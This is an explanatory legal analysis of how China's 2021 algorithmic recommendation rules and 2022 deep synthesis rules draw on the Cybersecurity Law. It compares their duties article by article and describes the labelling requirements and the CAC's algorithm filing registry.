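# How China's algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules build on the Cybersecurity Law

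## What are the two rules, and what does it mean that they cite the Cybersecurity Law?

China regulates recommendation algorithms and synthetic media through two agency rules. The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Recommendation Provisions) date from December 2021 and cover software that selects, ranks and filters what people see online. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions) followed in November 2022 and cover software that makes or alters text, sound, images and video, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, was the lead agency for both. Article 1 of each rule lists the legislation it is based on, starting with the Cybersecurity Law (the Law), a 2016 statute on network security and online content. When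 the agencies cited the Law, it did not contain the word "algorithm". The effect of the citation depends on how Chinese law ranks its instruments and how much a ministry may do on its own authority.

### The Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, passed the Law on 7 November 2016. The vote was 154 to none with one abstention, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The Law took effect on 1 June 2017. The Standing Committee first amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a legal bulletin on the amendment, calls the Law the core legislation in the country's cybersecurity framework.

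The Cybersecurity Law applies to the construction, operation, maintenance and use of networks in mainland China. Most of its duties fall on "network operators". DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), a translation of the 2016 text, defines these as network owners, network managers and providers of network services. The Law is relevant to algorithms because of the last group. A company that runs a short-video app, a search engine or a face-swapping tool provides a service over a network, so it counts as a network operator even if it does not own the network.

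The duties that matter for platforms are in two chapters. Chapter III, on network operations security, aims to keep systems running and intruders out. It requires internal security management, logs, incident plans and checks on users' real identity, with heavier obligations for critical infrastructure such as power and finance. Chapter IV, on network information security, deals with what passes through those systems. It covers personal information and requires operators to stop and report content that the law forbids. This second chapter stretches the ordinary sense of "cybersecurity", and the Law itself defines the term by stable, reliable networks and intact, confidential data, which a forbidden post on a well-run server does not threaten. Chinese officials nonetheless treat both subjects as parts of one field. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) quotes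 an official of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, who listed online information security beside network operation security among the systems that this "foundational statute" set up.

### The two rules

The CAC approved the Recommendation Provisions at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021. It issued them on 31 December jointly with the country's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, and two ministries, one for public security and one for industry and information technology. They took effect on 1 March 2022. An earlier draft had given the CAC alone the job of administering them. They apply to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China, and Article 2 defines that technology by listing five types of algorithm. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information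 Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate the five as follows (the examples are illustrations and do not come from the rule):

- generative or synthetic, such as a program that writes captions or produces images
- personalized recommendation, such as a video feed that adapts to each viewer
- ranking and selection, such as a list of trending topics
- search filter, such as the ordering of search results
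- dispatching and decision-making, such as the assignment of orders to delivery riders

The list is not exhaustive, since it ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies". It also covers more than the rule's title suggests, including the dispatch of couriers, which few people would call a recommendation.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions came out on 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023. The CAC issued them with the industry and public security ministries, this time without the market regulator. The rule defines "deep synthesis" as using deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The definition in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English text from a database of AI legislation, lists six groups of examples, which include question-and-answer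 dialogue, text-to-speech, face swapping and three-dimensional reconstruction. The rule therefore covers chatbots as well as deepfake apps.

The later rule also covers more kinds of company. It applies both to providers that offer deep synthesis to the public and to "technical supporters", the companies that supply them with the technology. It also places some duties on users and app stores.

The two rules overlap because deep synthesis uses generative algorithms, the first of the five types listed in the Recommendation Provisions. Article 19 of the deep synthesis rule (Cyberspace Administration of China, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) requires certain deep synthesis providers to follow the filing procedure that the Recommendation Provisions had already created.

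### Statute, regulation, rule

The Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions are departmental rules, the lowest of the three levels of national legislation that matter here. Statutes, which the NPC or its Standing Committee passes, rank highest. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues, come next, above the departmental rules that ministries and other central agencies issue. Article 99 of the Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes law, sets this order, and Article 102 gives departmental rules equal authority among themselves (official English text in China Daily, *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). Article 2 of each algorithm rule is consistent with this order, since it requires companies to comply with any statute or administrative regulation that provides otherwise.

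The Legislation Law also explains why several agencies signed each rule. When a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments, Article 92 leaves them a choice between asking the State Council for a regulation and making a joint rule. The agencies made a joint rule both times, which is presumably quicker but produces a weaker legal instrument.

Article 91 shows how much weaker a department's rules are by limiting what they may contain. A rule must concern how to implement a statute, or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without grounds in one of these instruments, the department may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, "increase their obligations", expand its own powers or cut back its own statutory duties. Chinese lawyers call the instrument that supplies the grounds the *shangwei fa*, or higher-level law.

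This numbering dates from a 2023 revision, after both algorithm rules had come into force, but the limit was already in Article 80 of the previous version. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which took effect in May 2018, also added it to the regulation on how departments make rules. The limit therefore applied when the CAC and its partners drafted the two rules. Without a higher-level law, the agencies could have issued little more than encouragement, because almost everything in the two rules is an obligation on companies.

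The executive largely enforces this limit itself. A department must file each new rule with the State Council within 30 days of promulgation. If a rule exceeds the department's authority or contravenes a higher-level law, Article 107 calls for its modification or annulment, and Article 108 gives the State Council the power to do this. Under Article 110, companies and citizens who think a State Council regulation or a local regulation contravenes a statute may recommend that the NPC Standing Committee review it, but the article does not list departmental rules.

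### What the citation in Article 1 establishes

Article 1 of each rule cites the same four texts in the same order: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, and the Measures on the Administration of Internet Information Services. The first three are statutes, and the fourth is a State Council regulation from 2000. Both lists end with a reference to other, unnamed laws and administrative regulations. The two articles differ only in their stated aims. Both mention socialist core values, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations, and the Recommendation Provisions add the healthy development of internet information services.

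The Cybersecurity Law's first place in the list carries little weight. The three statutes come before the regulation, which ranks below them, and are listed in order of adoption: 2016, June 2021 and August 2021. An agency that considered the Personal Information Protection Law the most important could have used the same order.

By citing the Law, the agencies present their rule as an implementation of it, as Article 91 requires. The citation also identifies the texts against which the rule can be reviewed. It does not give the rule the rank of a statute, or show that any given duty in the rule has a basis in the Law, because the limit in Article 91 applies to the norms a rule contains, and a rule may contain dozens. Some of these norms clearly draw on other law. Article 15 of the Recommendation Provisions, for example, forbids providers to use algorithms for monopolistic conduct, which is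 a matter of competition law. None of the four named texts is a competition statute, so only the closing reference to "other" laws could cover Article 15.

Neither rule cites a specific article of the Law, in Article 1 or elsewhere. A link between, for example, the identity checks in the Deep Synthesis Provisions and those in the Law is therefore an inference from matching wording, however obvious the match. The CAC's published commentary is just as general. An essay it ran in March 2022, available in English as CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, traces the graded treatment of algorithms in the Recommendation Provisions to a principle shared by the Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection Laws, but cites no article of any of them.

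It is also unclear how specific the basis in higher-level law must be, because Article 91 requires one without defining how closely it must fit. Under a generous reading, a general duty on network operators to manage what their users publish would support quite detailed instructions on how a platform screens its recommendations. Under a strict reading, the statute would have to contain the duty itself, and the agencies could set only the details of carrying it out. The choice of reading matters a great deal for duties that have no visible counterpart in the Law, but little where the rule and the statute have nearly the same wording.

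Practitioners do regard the Law as the main basis for rules on online content. Fang (2026), in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, an article for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, describes it as the most basic statute on the security of online content and the main higher-level basis for the regulations, departmental rules and lesser documents on content management. Fang Yu advises the law firm King & Wood Mallesons and holds a post in the Internet Society of China, so his view of the system is informed, though not official. He reasons that the Law set up the whole sequence of content control: users must not publish forbidden material, platforms must watch for it, and regulators step in to correct what platforms miss. His claim is about content rules as a class, so it applies to the parts of the two algorithm rules that deal with unlawful information, but not to those on couriers' working hours or a user's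 right to switch recommendations off.

### The 2025 amendment and the article numbers

The Law has had an article on artificial intelligence since 1 January 2026. The bill had no such article when the Standing Committee first considered it in September 2025. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee proposed adding it after Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI, according to the committee's report, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

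The first paragraph of the new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. The second paragraph comes mostly from the 2016 text, which had a sentence on state support for new ways of managing cybersecurity in the second paragraph of Article 18. The legislature moved that sentence to Article 20 and added AI as the named example.

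The grammatical subject throughout Article 20 is "the state". The article gives algorithm providers no duties, and none of the penalty clauses in the amended law refers to it (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, CSET's English translation, 2026). In *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026), Zhao Peng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, similarly described the change as expressing a position that the state should encourage the technology and also see that it becomes part of society without harming people's legal rights. The agencies cannot have relied on the article in 2021 and 2022. A future rule on AI could cite its words about risk monitoring and supervision, but the Legislation Law again leaves open whether a sentence addressed to the state would count as grounds for new obligations on companies.

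For anyone comparing the Law with the two rules, the amendment's more practical effect is that it renumbered most of the articles. A new Article 3, on the leadership of the Communist Party, raised the numbers of the old Articles 3 to 18 by one. A new Article 20 raised those of the old Articles 19 to 60 by two, so the old Article 21, on the protection of networks, is now 23, and the old Article 24, on users' real identity, is now 26. After the old Article 60, in the chapter on penalties, the legislature also merged and inserted articles while raising the fines, so the numbers no longer shift by a fixed amount.

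The two rules did not need correcting when the Law's articles were renumbered, because they cite the Law only by name. But commentary from before 2026 uses the old numbers, which were also in force when the agencies wrote the rules. References to the Law below therefore give the 2016 number first and the current number in brackets, as in Article 21 (now 23) and Article 24 (now 26).

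## Which duties in the Cybersecurity Law do the two rules apply to algorithms?

The two rules adopt most of the Law's general duties on network operators. They repeat some almost word for word and apply others, in broadly the same form, to things the Law never mentions, such as a viewer's interest profile or the text a user types into an image generator.

The table below pairs articles that have similar wording, so each match is an inference. The article numbers come from DigiChina's translation of the 2016 text, CSET's translation of the amended text, and the English versions of the two rules by Toner and colleagues and AGORA.

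| Duty in the Law | Article, 2016 (now) | Recommendation Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security systems and people responsible for them | 21 (23) | 7, 8 | 7, 15 | Regular review of the algorithm, ethics review, anti-fraud measures |
| Network logs, kept at least six months | 21 (23) | 28 | 10, 16 | Logs tied to content review and labelling, with no period of their own |
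| Real-name checks | 24 (26) | No direct match; 7 mentions user registration | 9 | Verification of the identity, and a list of ways to do it |
| Incident response | 25 (27) | 7 | 7 | Very little |
| Protection of personal information | 40–44 (42–46) | 7 | 7, 14 | Cover for training data; prompts for consent before a user edits someone's face or voice |
| Officials' duty of confidentiality | 45 (47) | 29 | None | Extension to outside bodies that take part in assessments |
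| Stopping and reporting unlawful content | 47 (49) | 9, 10 | 10, 11 | Detection databases, limits on user profiles, review of inputs and outputs, correction of rumours |
| Complaints | 49 (51) | 22 | 12 | Time limits for a response, and feedback on the outcome |
| Cooperation with inspectors | 49 (51) | 28 | 21 | Technical and data support for the inspectors |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks. The Law requires operators to cooperate with the CAC's inspections, but it requires them to give "technical support and assistance" only to the police and state security bodies, in old Article 28 (now 30). The two rules require providers to give it to the internet and telecommunications regulators too. Both rules list incident response only as one of the systems a provider must have, and leave the content of the plan to the Law.

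### Unlawful content

Old Article 47 (now 49) requires network operators to manage the information their users publish. An operator that discovers information prohibited by a statute or administrative regulation must stop transmitting it, delete it or take similar measures, prevent it from spreading, save the records and report to the authorities. Article 9 of the Recommendation Provisions lists the same five steps in the same order, which makes it the closest match in the table. But Article 9 is not limited to what users publish, so it would also cover an unlawful caption generated by the platform's own software.

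The Cybersecurity Law's duty to deal with unlawful content starts when the operator discovers it, and the rules add duties that apply earlier. Article 9 of the recommendation rule requires providers to build a database of features for identifying unlawful and harmful information, with standards and procedures for adding entries. The rule does not define "feature", but likely examples are a banned phrase or the digital fingerprint of a known video. A platform that had met its duty under the Law by responding to reports must now maintain tools to look for unlawful material itself.

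Article 10 of the same rule forbids providers to record keywords for unlawful or harmful information as a user's interests, or to use them as tags for recommending content. A recommendation system typically records what each person seems to like and uses those interests, or tags, to choose the next item. If someone watches several clips promoting illegal gambling, the system could record gambling as an interest and recommend more of them. Deleting each clip would satisfy old Article 47, but the system could still use the viewer's profile to recommend similar clips.

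Article 10 of the deep synthesis rule requires providers to review both the data users enter and the results, by technical or manual means, and to keep their own feature database. The review therefore covers prompts and photographs that users never publish, while the wording of old Article 47 covers only "information published by users". An agency could argue that checking inputs is a practical way to manage what users publish later. That argument is plausible for an app with a public feed, but less so for a tool that only saves files to a phone.

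The Law's duty to remove and report content applies to information that a statute or administrative regulation prohibits. Both rules also cover "harmful" information (*buliang xinxi*, which AGORA's text translates as "negative"), which includes material no law bans outright. The Recommendation Provisions treat the two kinds separately and require harmful information to be handled under separate regulations on the "ecology" of online content. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require both kinds to be reported to the authorities, which goes beyond old Article 47.

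### Real-name checks

Old Article 24 (now 26) covers operators that provide internet or telephone access, domain names, messaging or "information publication" services. They must require users to give their real identity when they sign up, and must refuse service to anyone who does not.

Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to verify users' identities, not just request identity details. It suggests doing so by mobile number, identity card number, unified social credit code (the registration number of a company or other organisation) or the state's online identity service. The duty applies to all users of deep synthesis services, including those who publish nothing. Unless the phrase "in accordance with law" limits the check to cases where a statute already requires one, Article 9 covers a face-swap tool with no public feed, which would not obviously fall under old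 Article 24. The ban on serving unverified users covers only publication services.

Some evidence beyond the wording suggests that regulators derive identity checks from the Law. In November 2019 the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video, the first to deal with deepfakes in any detail. China Services Info's *China issues regulation for online audio video services* reports that those rules called for identity verification "in accordance with cyber-security laws".

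The Recommendation Provisions have no article requiring real-name registration. They list user registration among the systems a provider must manage, and Article 14 forbids using algorithms to register false accounts. The omission makes little difference to a video platform, because old Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law applies directly to services that let users publish.

### Internal security systems

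Article 21 (now Article 23) belongs to a national scheme that sorts networks into five levels by how much harm a successful attack would cause. At every level, operators must write internal security rules, name the people responsible, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep logs for at least six months, and classify, back up and encrypt data. The stated purpose is to protect networks from interference and unauthorised access, and data from leaks, theft and falsification.

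Article 7 of each rule takes the same administrative form, requiring companies to set up management systems, including for data security and incident response, and to back them with technical measures. The Recommendation Provisions also require specialist staff in proportion to the size of the service. Both lists go beyond security by requiring companies to review how their algorithms work and whether they are ethical, and Article 8 of the Recommendation Provisions bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. A video feed that keeps people watching until three in the morning may still be secure in the sense of old Article 21, because nobody has broken into it and it is working as designed.

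The two rules therefore take their method from the Law but apply it to mostly new risks. Old Article 21 ends with a catch-all for "other obligations", but it covers only obligations set by laws and administrative regulations. A departmental rule is neither, so the agencies could not use the catch-all to add duties of their own.

The two rules rely more heavily on the Cybersecurity Law for the duty to keep logs. They require providers to keep records "according to the law" or under "relevant state provisions", but neither rule sets a retention period. The six-month period comes from old Article 21 of the law, which covers logs of network operation and security incidents. It is less clear whether the same period applies to a record of who made which synthetic video.

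### A fake news clip, step by step

Suppose a short-video app offers a face-swap tool, and a user uses it to put a well-known newsreader's face on a clip announcing that a bank has failed. The app recommends videos and makes synthetic ones, so both rules apply.

1. The app verifies the user's identity, for example through a mobile number, under Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Old Article 24 (now 26) of the Law would require identity information anyway, because the app publishes videos.
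2. Before the swap, the app prompts the user to notify the newsreader and obtain separate consent (Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 14). The 2016 Law required only consent. Separate consent is a term from the Personal Information Protection Law. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, tell companies to build a consent pop-up into the editing process.
3. The app reviews the uploaded footage and the finished clip (Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 10). The nearest basis in the Law is the general duty in old Article 47 (now 49) to manage what users publish. If the review catches the clip, it should go no further, because Article 6 of the same rule bans fake news.
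4. If the review misses it, the clip still needs two marks: a technical one that does not interfere with use, and a visible label, since face swapping is on the list of services that might mislead the public (Deep Synthesis Provisions, Articles 16 and 17). The Law has no labelling duty.
5. A viewer complains, and the app discovers that the story is false. It must stop transmitting the clip, delete it and prevent it from spreading, under Article 9 of the Recommendation Provisions and old Article 47. It must also act against the user, with measures that range from a warning to closing the account (Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 10), and publish a correction (Article 11).
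6. The app keeps records of the clip and of what it did, which old Article 47 and both rules require. The six-month minimum for network logs comes from old Article 21 (now 23).
7. Finally, the app reports the clip. Old Article 47 refers to the "relevant competent departments", and Article 9 of the Recommendation Provisions specifies the CAC's departments among them.

Old Article 47 requires removal of the clip only if a statute or administrative regulation prohibits the information in it. Old Article 12 (now 13) bans false information that disrupts the economic or social order, and a false report of a bank failure could well do that. A fake report that a film star had retired probably would not. For that report, the app would have to rely on the rules' own ban on fake news, which has no such condition.

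The closest precedent for the correction in step 5 is also outside the Law. Article 13 of the 2019 audio and video rules already required platforms to refute rumours that users spread with deep learning, according to the summary in China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020).

### Duties that come from other laws

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of both rules, but noted that they also protect users against price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The Cybersecurity Law does little to explain these protections. Most of those that concern individual users closely follow Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers automated decision-making (National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic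 of China* (2021)).

The right to switch off personalised recommendations is the best known. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that push information or marketing to people by automated decision-making to offer either an option not based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. Article 17 of the Recommendation Provisions has the same two alternatives. It also requires providers to stop at once when a user switches the service off, and to let users choose or delete the tags used to target them. Old Article 43 (now 45) of the Cybersecurity Law lets people have personal information deleted only when an operator has collected or used it in breach of the law or an agreement.

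China Justice Observer credits the Personal Information Protection Law with regulating recommendation algorithms for the first time, but Article 18 of China's 2018 *E-Commerce Law* set a narrower precedent. It requires online sellers that tailor search results to a consumer's habits to offer untailored results too.

Users had the right to turn off personalised recommendations, but the switch could be hard to find. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese commentary on the rule's entry into force, reports that apps such as Zhihu and Taobao had added the option. Its author, an IT professional, still needed some time to find the switch in several major apps, even though he was looking for it. He suggested requiring express permission before personalisation starts, which neither Article 24 nor Article 17 does.

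The duty to explain follows the same statute less closely. Article 24 of that statute lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Article 17 of the Recommendation Provisions also requires an explanation, without mentioning a request, but leaves out the right to refuse. Article 16 adds a general duty to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of the recommendation service. The closest provision in the 2016 Law, old Article 41 (now 43), requires operators to publish their rules for collecting and using personal information, which a company could do in full without revealing how it ranks videos.

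Price discrimination is a simpler case. Article 24 forbids "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices and other transaction conditions. Article 21 of the Recommendation Provisions repeats the ban for consumers and lists their preferences and trading habits as examples of forbidden grounds. It also mentions consumers' right to fair trading, which comes from consumer law.

None of this explains Article 20, on workers who get their jobs through an algorithm. Providers must protect these workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and must improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, working time and rewards. The more likely legal source is the Labour Law, which lists pay, rest and holidays among workers' basic rights, although it was written for employees and many couriers are not formally employed by the platform. Article 1 covers this duty only through its reference to "other"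 laws, as it does the ban on monopolistic conduct. The political source is clearer. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) presents its subject as a case study in how a group of workers influenced technology policy.

A few more duties resemble tasks that the Law gives to the state. Recommendation providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in trending lists (Articles 6 and 11) and adapt their services to minors (Article 18). Under old Articles 6 and 13 of the Law (now 7 and 14), the state promotes socialist core values and provides a healthy online environment for minors, but neither article places a duty on platforms.

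### Labels on synthetic content

The clearest precedent for the labelling duty is the 2019 audio and video rules, which required conspicuous marks on content that providers or users had made with deep learning or virtual reality. In a published December 2019 interview, a Cyberspace Administration of China official gave deepfakes as a reason for those rules, saying the technology concentrated and amplified existing risks to political and public security. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, counts face-swap apps among the influences on China's AI rules. The labelling duty does not come from the Personal Information Protection Law, since a synthetic video of an invented person contains nobody's personal information.

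By 2022 the duty to label synthetic content applied to both the providers of the tools that made it and the platforms that distributed it. The Deep Synthesis Provisions required providers to mark the content their tools produced, and Article 18 forbade anyone to use technical means to remove, alter or hide the marks. Article 9 of the Recommendation Provisions required platforms to label any unlabelled synthetic content they discovered before distributing it further. Neither rule specified how a platform should recognise synthetic content that its maker had not marked.

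The labelling measures of 2025 fill much of that gap. The CAC issued them on 7 March with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator, according to its official notice, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and they took effect on 1 September. The full text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in a file's metadata. It specifies where explicit labels go in each medium, such as on a video's opening screen or around the player. The implicit label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

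Platforms must then check the metadata of what users upload, and the wording of the notice to viewers depends on the evidence:

- if the metadata identifies the file as synthetic, the platform says that it is
- if the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform says that it may be
- if there is neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, it says that it suspects so

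The fake bank clip would therefore keep its label if someone downloaded it and posted it on a rival app, as long as the metadata survived. Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it, and app stores must check the labelling materials of apps that offer generative AI. The measures also forbid faking labels and supplying tools to tamper with them, but only when the act is "malicious". Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions does not have this condition.

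The one relaxation of the labelling duty is that a provider may give a user content without an explicit label on request, if the service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. Old Article 21 of the Law set the same minimum period for logs, which is here applied expressly to synthetic content.

Chinese scholars have criticized the measures. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* finds that the measures assign overlapping duties to different parties, set inconsistent standards for fulfilling them and provide no remedies. The duties overlap for the short-video app, which must label the clip because it makes the tool and check the clip again because it distributes it.

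Article 1 of the labelling measures names the Cybersecurity Law, the two algorithm rules and the 2023 measures on generative AI, and no other statute. The agencies evidently regard the Law as the statutory basis for labelling, even though it never mentions labels. They may now have a better argument for this than they did in 2022. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) reports that a mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect on the same day as the measures, and old Article 22 (now 24) of the Law requires network products and services to comply with mandatory national standards. On that reading, a service that ignores the standard breaches the statute as well as the agencies' rules.

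## How does the algorithm registry work, and what does it reveal?

The algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis rules require certain services to submit information about their algorithms to the CAC, which publishes part of it in an online registry. The Cybersecurity Law itself contains no such filing duty. The test for which services must file comes from an earlier CAC rule based on the Law, but the agencies set out their plan for a filing system in a policy document that cites no statute.

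### The 2018 test and the 2021 plan

Filing is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity". A 2017 rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China had already used both ideas to grade the risk of new technologies at online news services. In 2018 the CAC took the test beyond news, in a rule on security assessments that took effect on 30 November. Creemers (2018), in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, provides an English text. Article 1 names the Cybersecurity Law first among three legal bases, and Article 2 puts two groups of services within the test:

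- forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and the like, including such functions inside another service
- any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions, or that can move the public to take part in specific activities

The definition has no minimum number of users, so a small hobby forum meets it as clearly as a national platform does. A shopping app could meet it by adding a chat group.

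Services that meet the test must assess their own security or hire someone to do it. They must do so when they launch, when new technology or user growth greatly changes their influence, when unlawful or harmful information has spread despite their safeguards, or when the authorities tell them to in writing. For a launch or a new technology, they must submit the assessment report to the local internet regulator and the police before the service goes online.

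The assessment must cover identity checks, logs, complaints channels, protection of personal data, and arrangements for helping the police and state security bodies. This list resembles the Law's duties, though the match is again inferred from the wording. The 2018 rule also covers arrangements for giving the CAC technical or data support, which the Recommendation Provisions made a duty for algorithm providers three years later. Creemers comments that the rule increased self-inspection without adding new restrictions on content.

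Nine agencies, including the CAC and the Communist Party's propaganda department, set out the plan for filing algorithms in guiding opinions issued on 17 September 2021. In point 9, they tell officials to set up filing systems, clarify which algorithms they cover and publish the results (*Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*, translated by Tai and Creemers, 2021). The agencies addressed the opinions to their local offices and invoked the policy plans of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The opinions could explain why the CAC wanted a registry, but they are not a statute or a State Council regulation, so they could hardly serve as the higher-level law for a new duty on companies. The CAC approved the Recommendation Provisions two months later.

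### From launch to filing number

Article 24 of the Recommendation Provisions requires providers with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities to file within 10 working days of starting the service. The rule does not define those terms. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the filing duty, law student Liu (2025) notes that anyone applying the rule has to borrow the definition from 2018, and warns that companies and regulators could disagree about who is covered.

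Advisers recommend reading the test broadly. Wang and Yang (2024), in *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, a client article from the law firm Guantao, suggest that any service offering information to the public may fall within it. A Guangzhou city government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, goes further and tells all companies to file if they use algorithmic recommendation to provide internet information services. This is broader than Article 24, even though a comment in the guide quotes the paragraph that limits filing to services within the test.

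The article requires a provider to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Another law firm's guide, Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, explains that the online form divides this into three steps. The company first enters its own details and uploads a document on its algorithm security staff and policies. Once CAC staff have approved these, it describes the algorithm and then the products that use it.

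If the materials are complete, Article 25 requires the CAC or its provincial counterpart to accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse the filing within the same period and explain why. The article gives no other ground for refusal, although lawyers dispute whether filing works as a licence in practice.

Suppose a company launches a short-video app with a recommended feed, but no synthetic media tools, on Monday 6 July 2026. Counting working days from the day after each event, its timetable would be:

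- **Before 6 July:** the company submits its security assessment report under the 2018 rule, which Article 27 of the Recommendation Provisions brings in by requiring an assessment under "relevant State regulations".
- **20 July:** last day to file the algorithm.
- **31 August:** last day for the authority to accept or refuse a filing it received on 20 July. Once it has a number, the company must display it prominently in the app, with a link to the public entry (Article 26).
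- **15 September:** last day to update the filing if the company changed the type of algorithm on 1 September.
- **30 November:** last day to cancel the filing if the app closed on 2 November.

The app could therefore run for eight weeks without a filing number and still comply with Article 24. Unlike the security assessment, the algorithm filing can come after launch. The wait may also be longer, because authorities can send materials back for revision. Zhong Lun reports from its own cases that filing can take more than two months.

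The filing system went online on 1 March 2022, the day the Recommendation Provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced it with a single system for algorithm, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain filings, at the same web address. Article 24 still refers to the old system by name. If the invented company waited until the last day to cancel its filing, it would have had to use the new system.

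### Technical supporters and app stores

Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires deep synthesis providers that meet the test to follow the same procedure. AGORA's English text omits the article's reference to the Recommendation Provisions, so filing looks like a separate duty. The reference appears in the Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China and in the translation on CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law.

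Article 19 also extends filing to technical supporters, which must carry out the same formalities "with reference to" (*canzhao*) the paragraph on providers. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a supporter must file only if it meets the public opinion test itself. For example, a company that sells a voice-cloning model to businesses may have no public forum and no direct contact with the public. Xie and colleagues apply the test to both providers and supporters.

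Zhong Lun advises that a company buying deep synthesis technology must still file as a provider, whether or not its supplier has filed. A company that both develops the technology and offers it to the public must file once in each role. If one firm sells a face-swapping model to three apps that meet the test for filing, the registry could therefore have four filings for essentially the same technology.

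Article 20 requires providers to carry out a security assessment when they launch a new product, application or function that meets the public opinion test, but it does not mention technical supporters. Article 15 requires both groups to carry out an assessment when they supply models, templates or other tools that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, or depict special objects or scenes that may involve national security or the national image. The Article 15 requirement does not depend on the public opinion test, so the seller of the voice-cloning model would need an assessment even without a public forum.

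Article 13 requires app stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps, and to respond to violations by refusing to list an app, issuing a warning, suspending its service or removing it. Wang and Yang report that by August 2024, stores including those of Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi required a completed algorithm filing before they would list a deep synthesis or generative AI app. Developers that depend on these stores therefore benefit little from the 10 working days allowed for filing after launch, because they must file before they can launch there.

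The stores' requirement did not yet cover apps with only other types of algorithm, so the invented short-video app would have had its eight weeks. Wang and Yang also mention that nearly a hundred generative AI apps disappeared from Apple's store in August 2023. Citing unnamed sources, they say this may have been linked to missing filings.

### What the public sees and what the CAC receives

The CAC released the first 30 entries in August 2022. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and most consisted of a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a microblogging platform, amounts to this formula:

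(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

The entry does not explain how Weibo measures any of these quantities or sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed what the entry does disclose.

They then compared the public entries with the registry's user manual, which contained screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. On one form, companies must give the name and source of every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Another form has a space for uploading the security self-assessment as a PDF. None of this appears in the public entries. The manual also gives the titles of sections on algorithm strategy and risk prevention, but doesn't show what companies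 must enter there.

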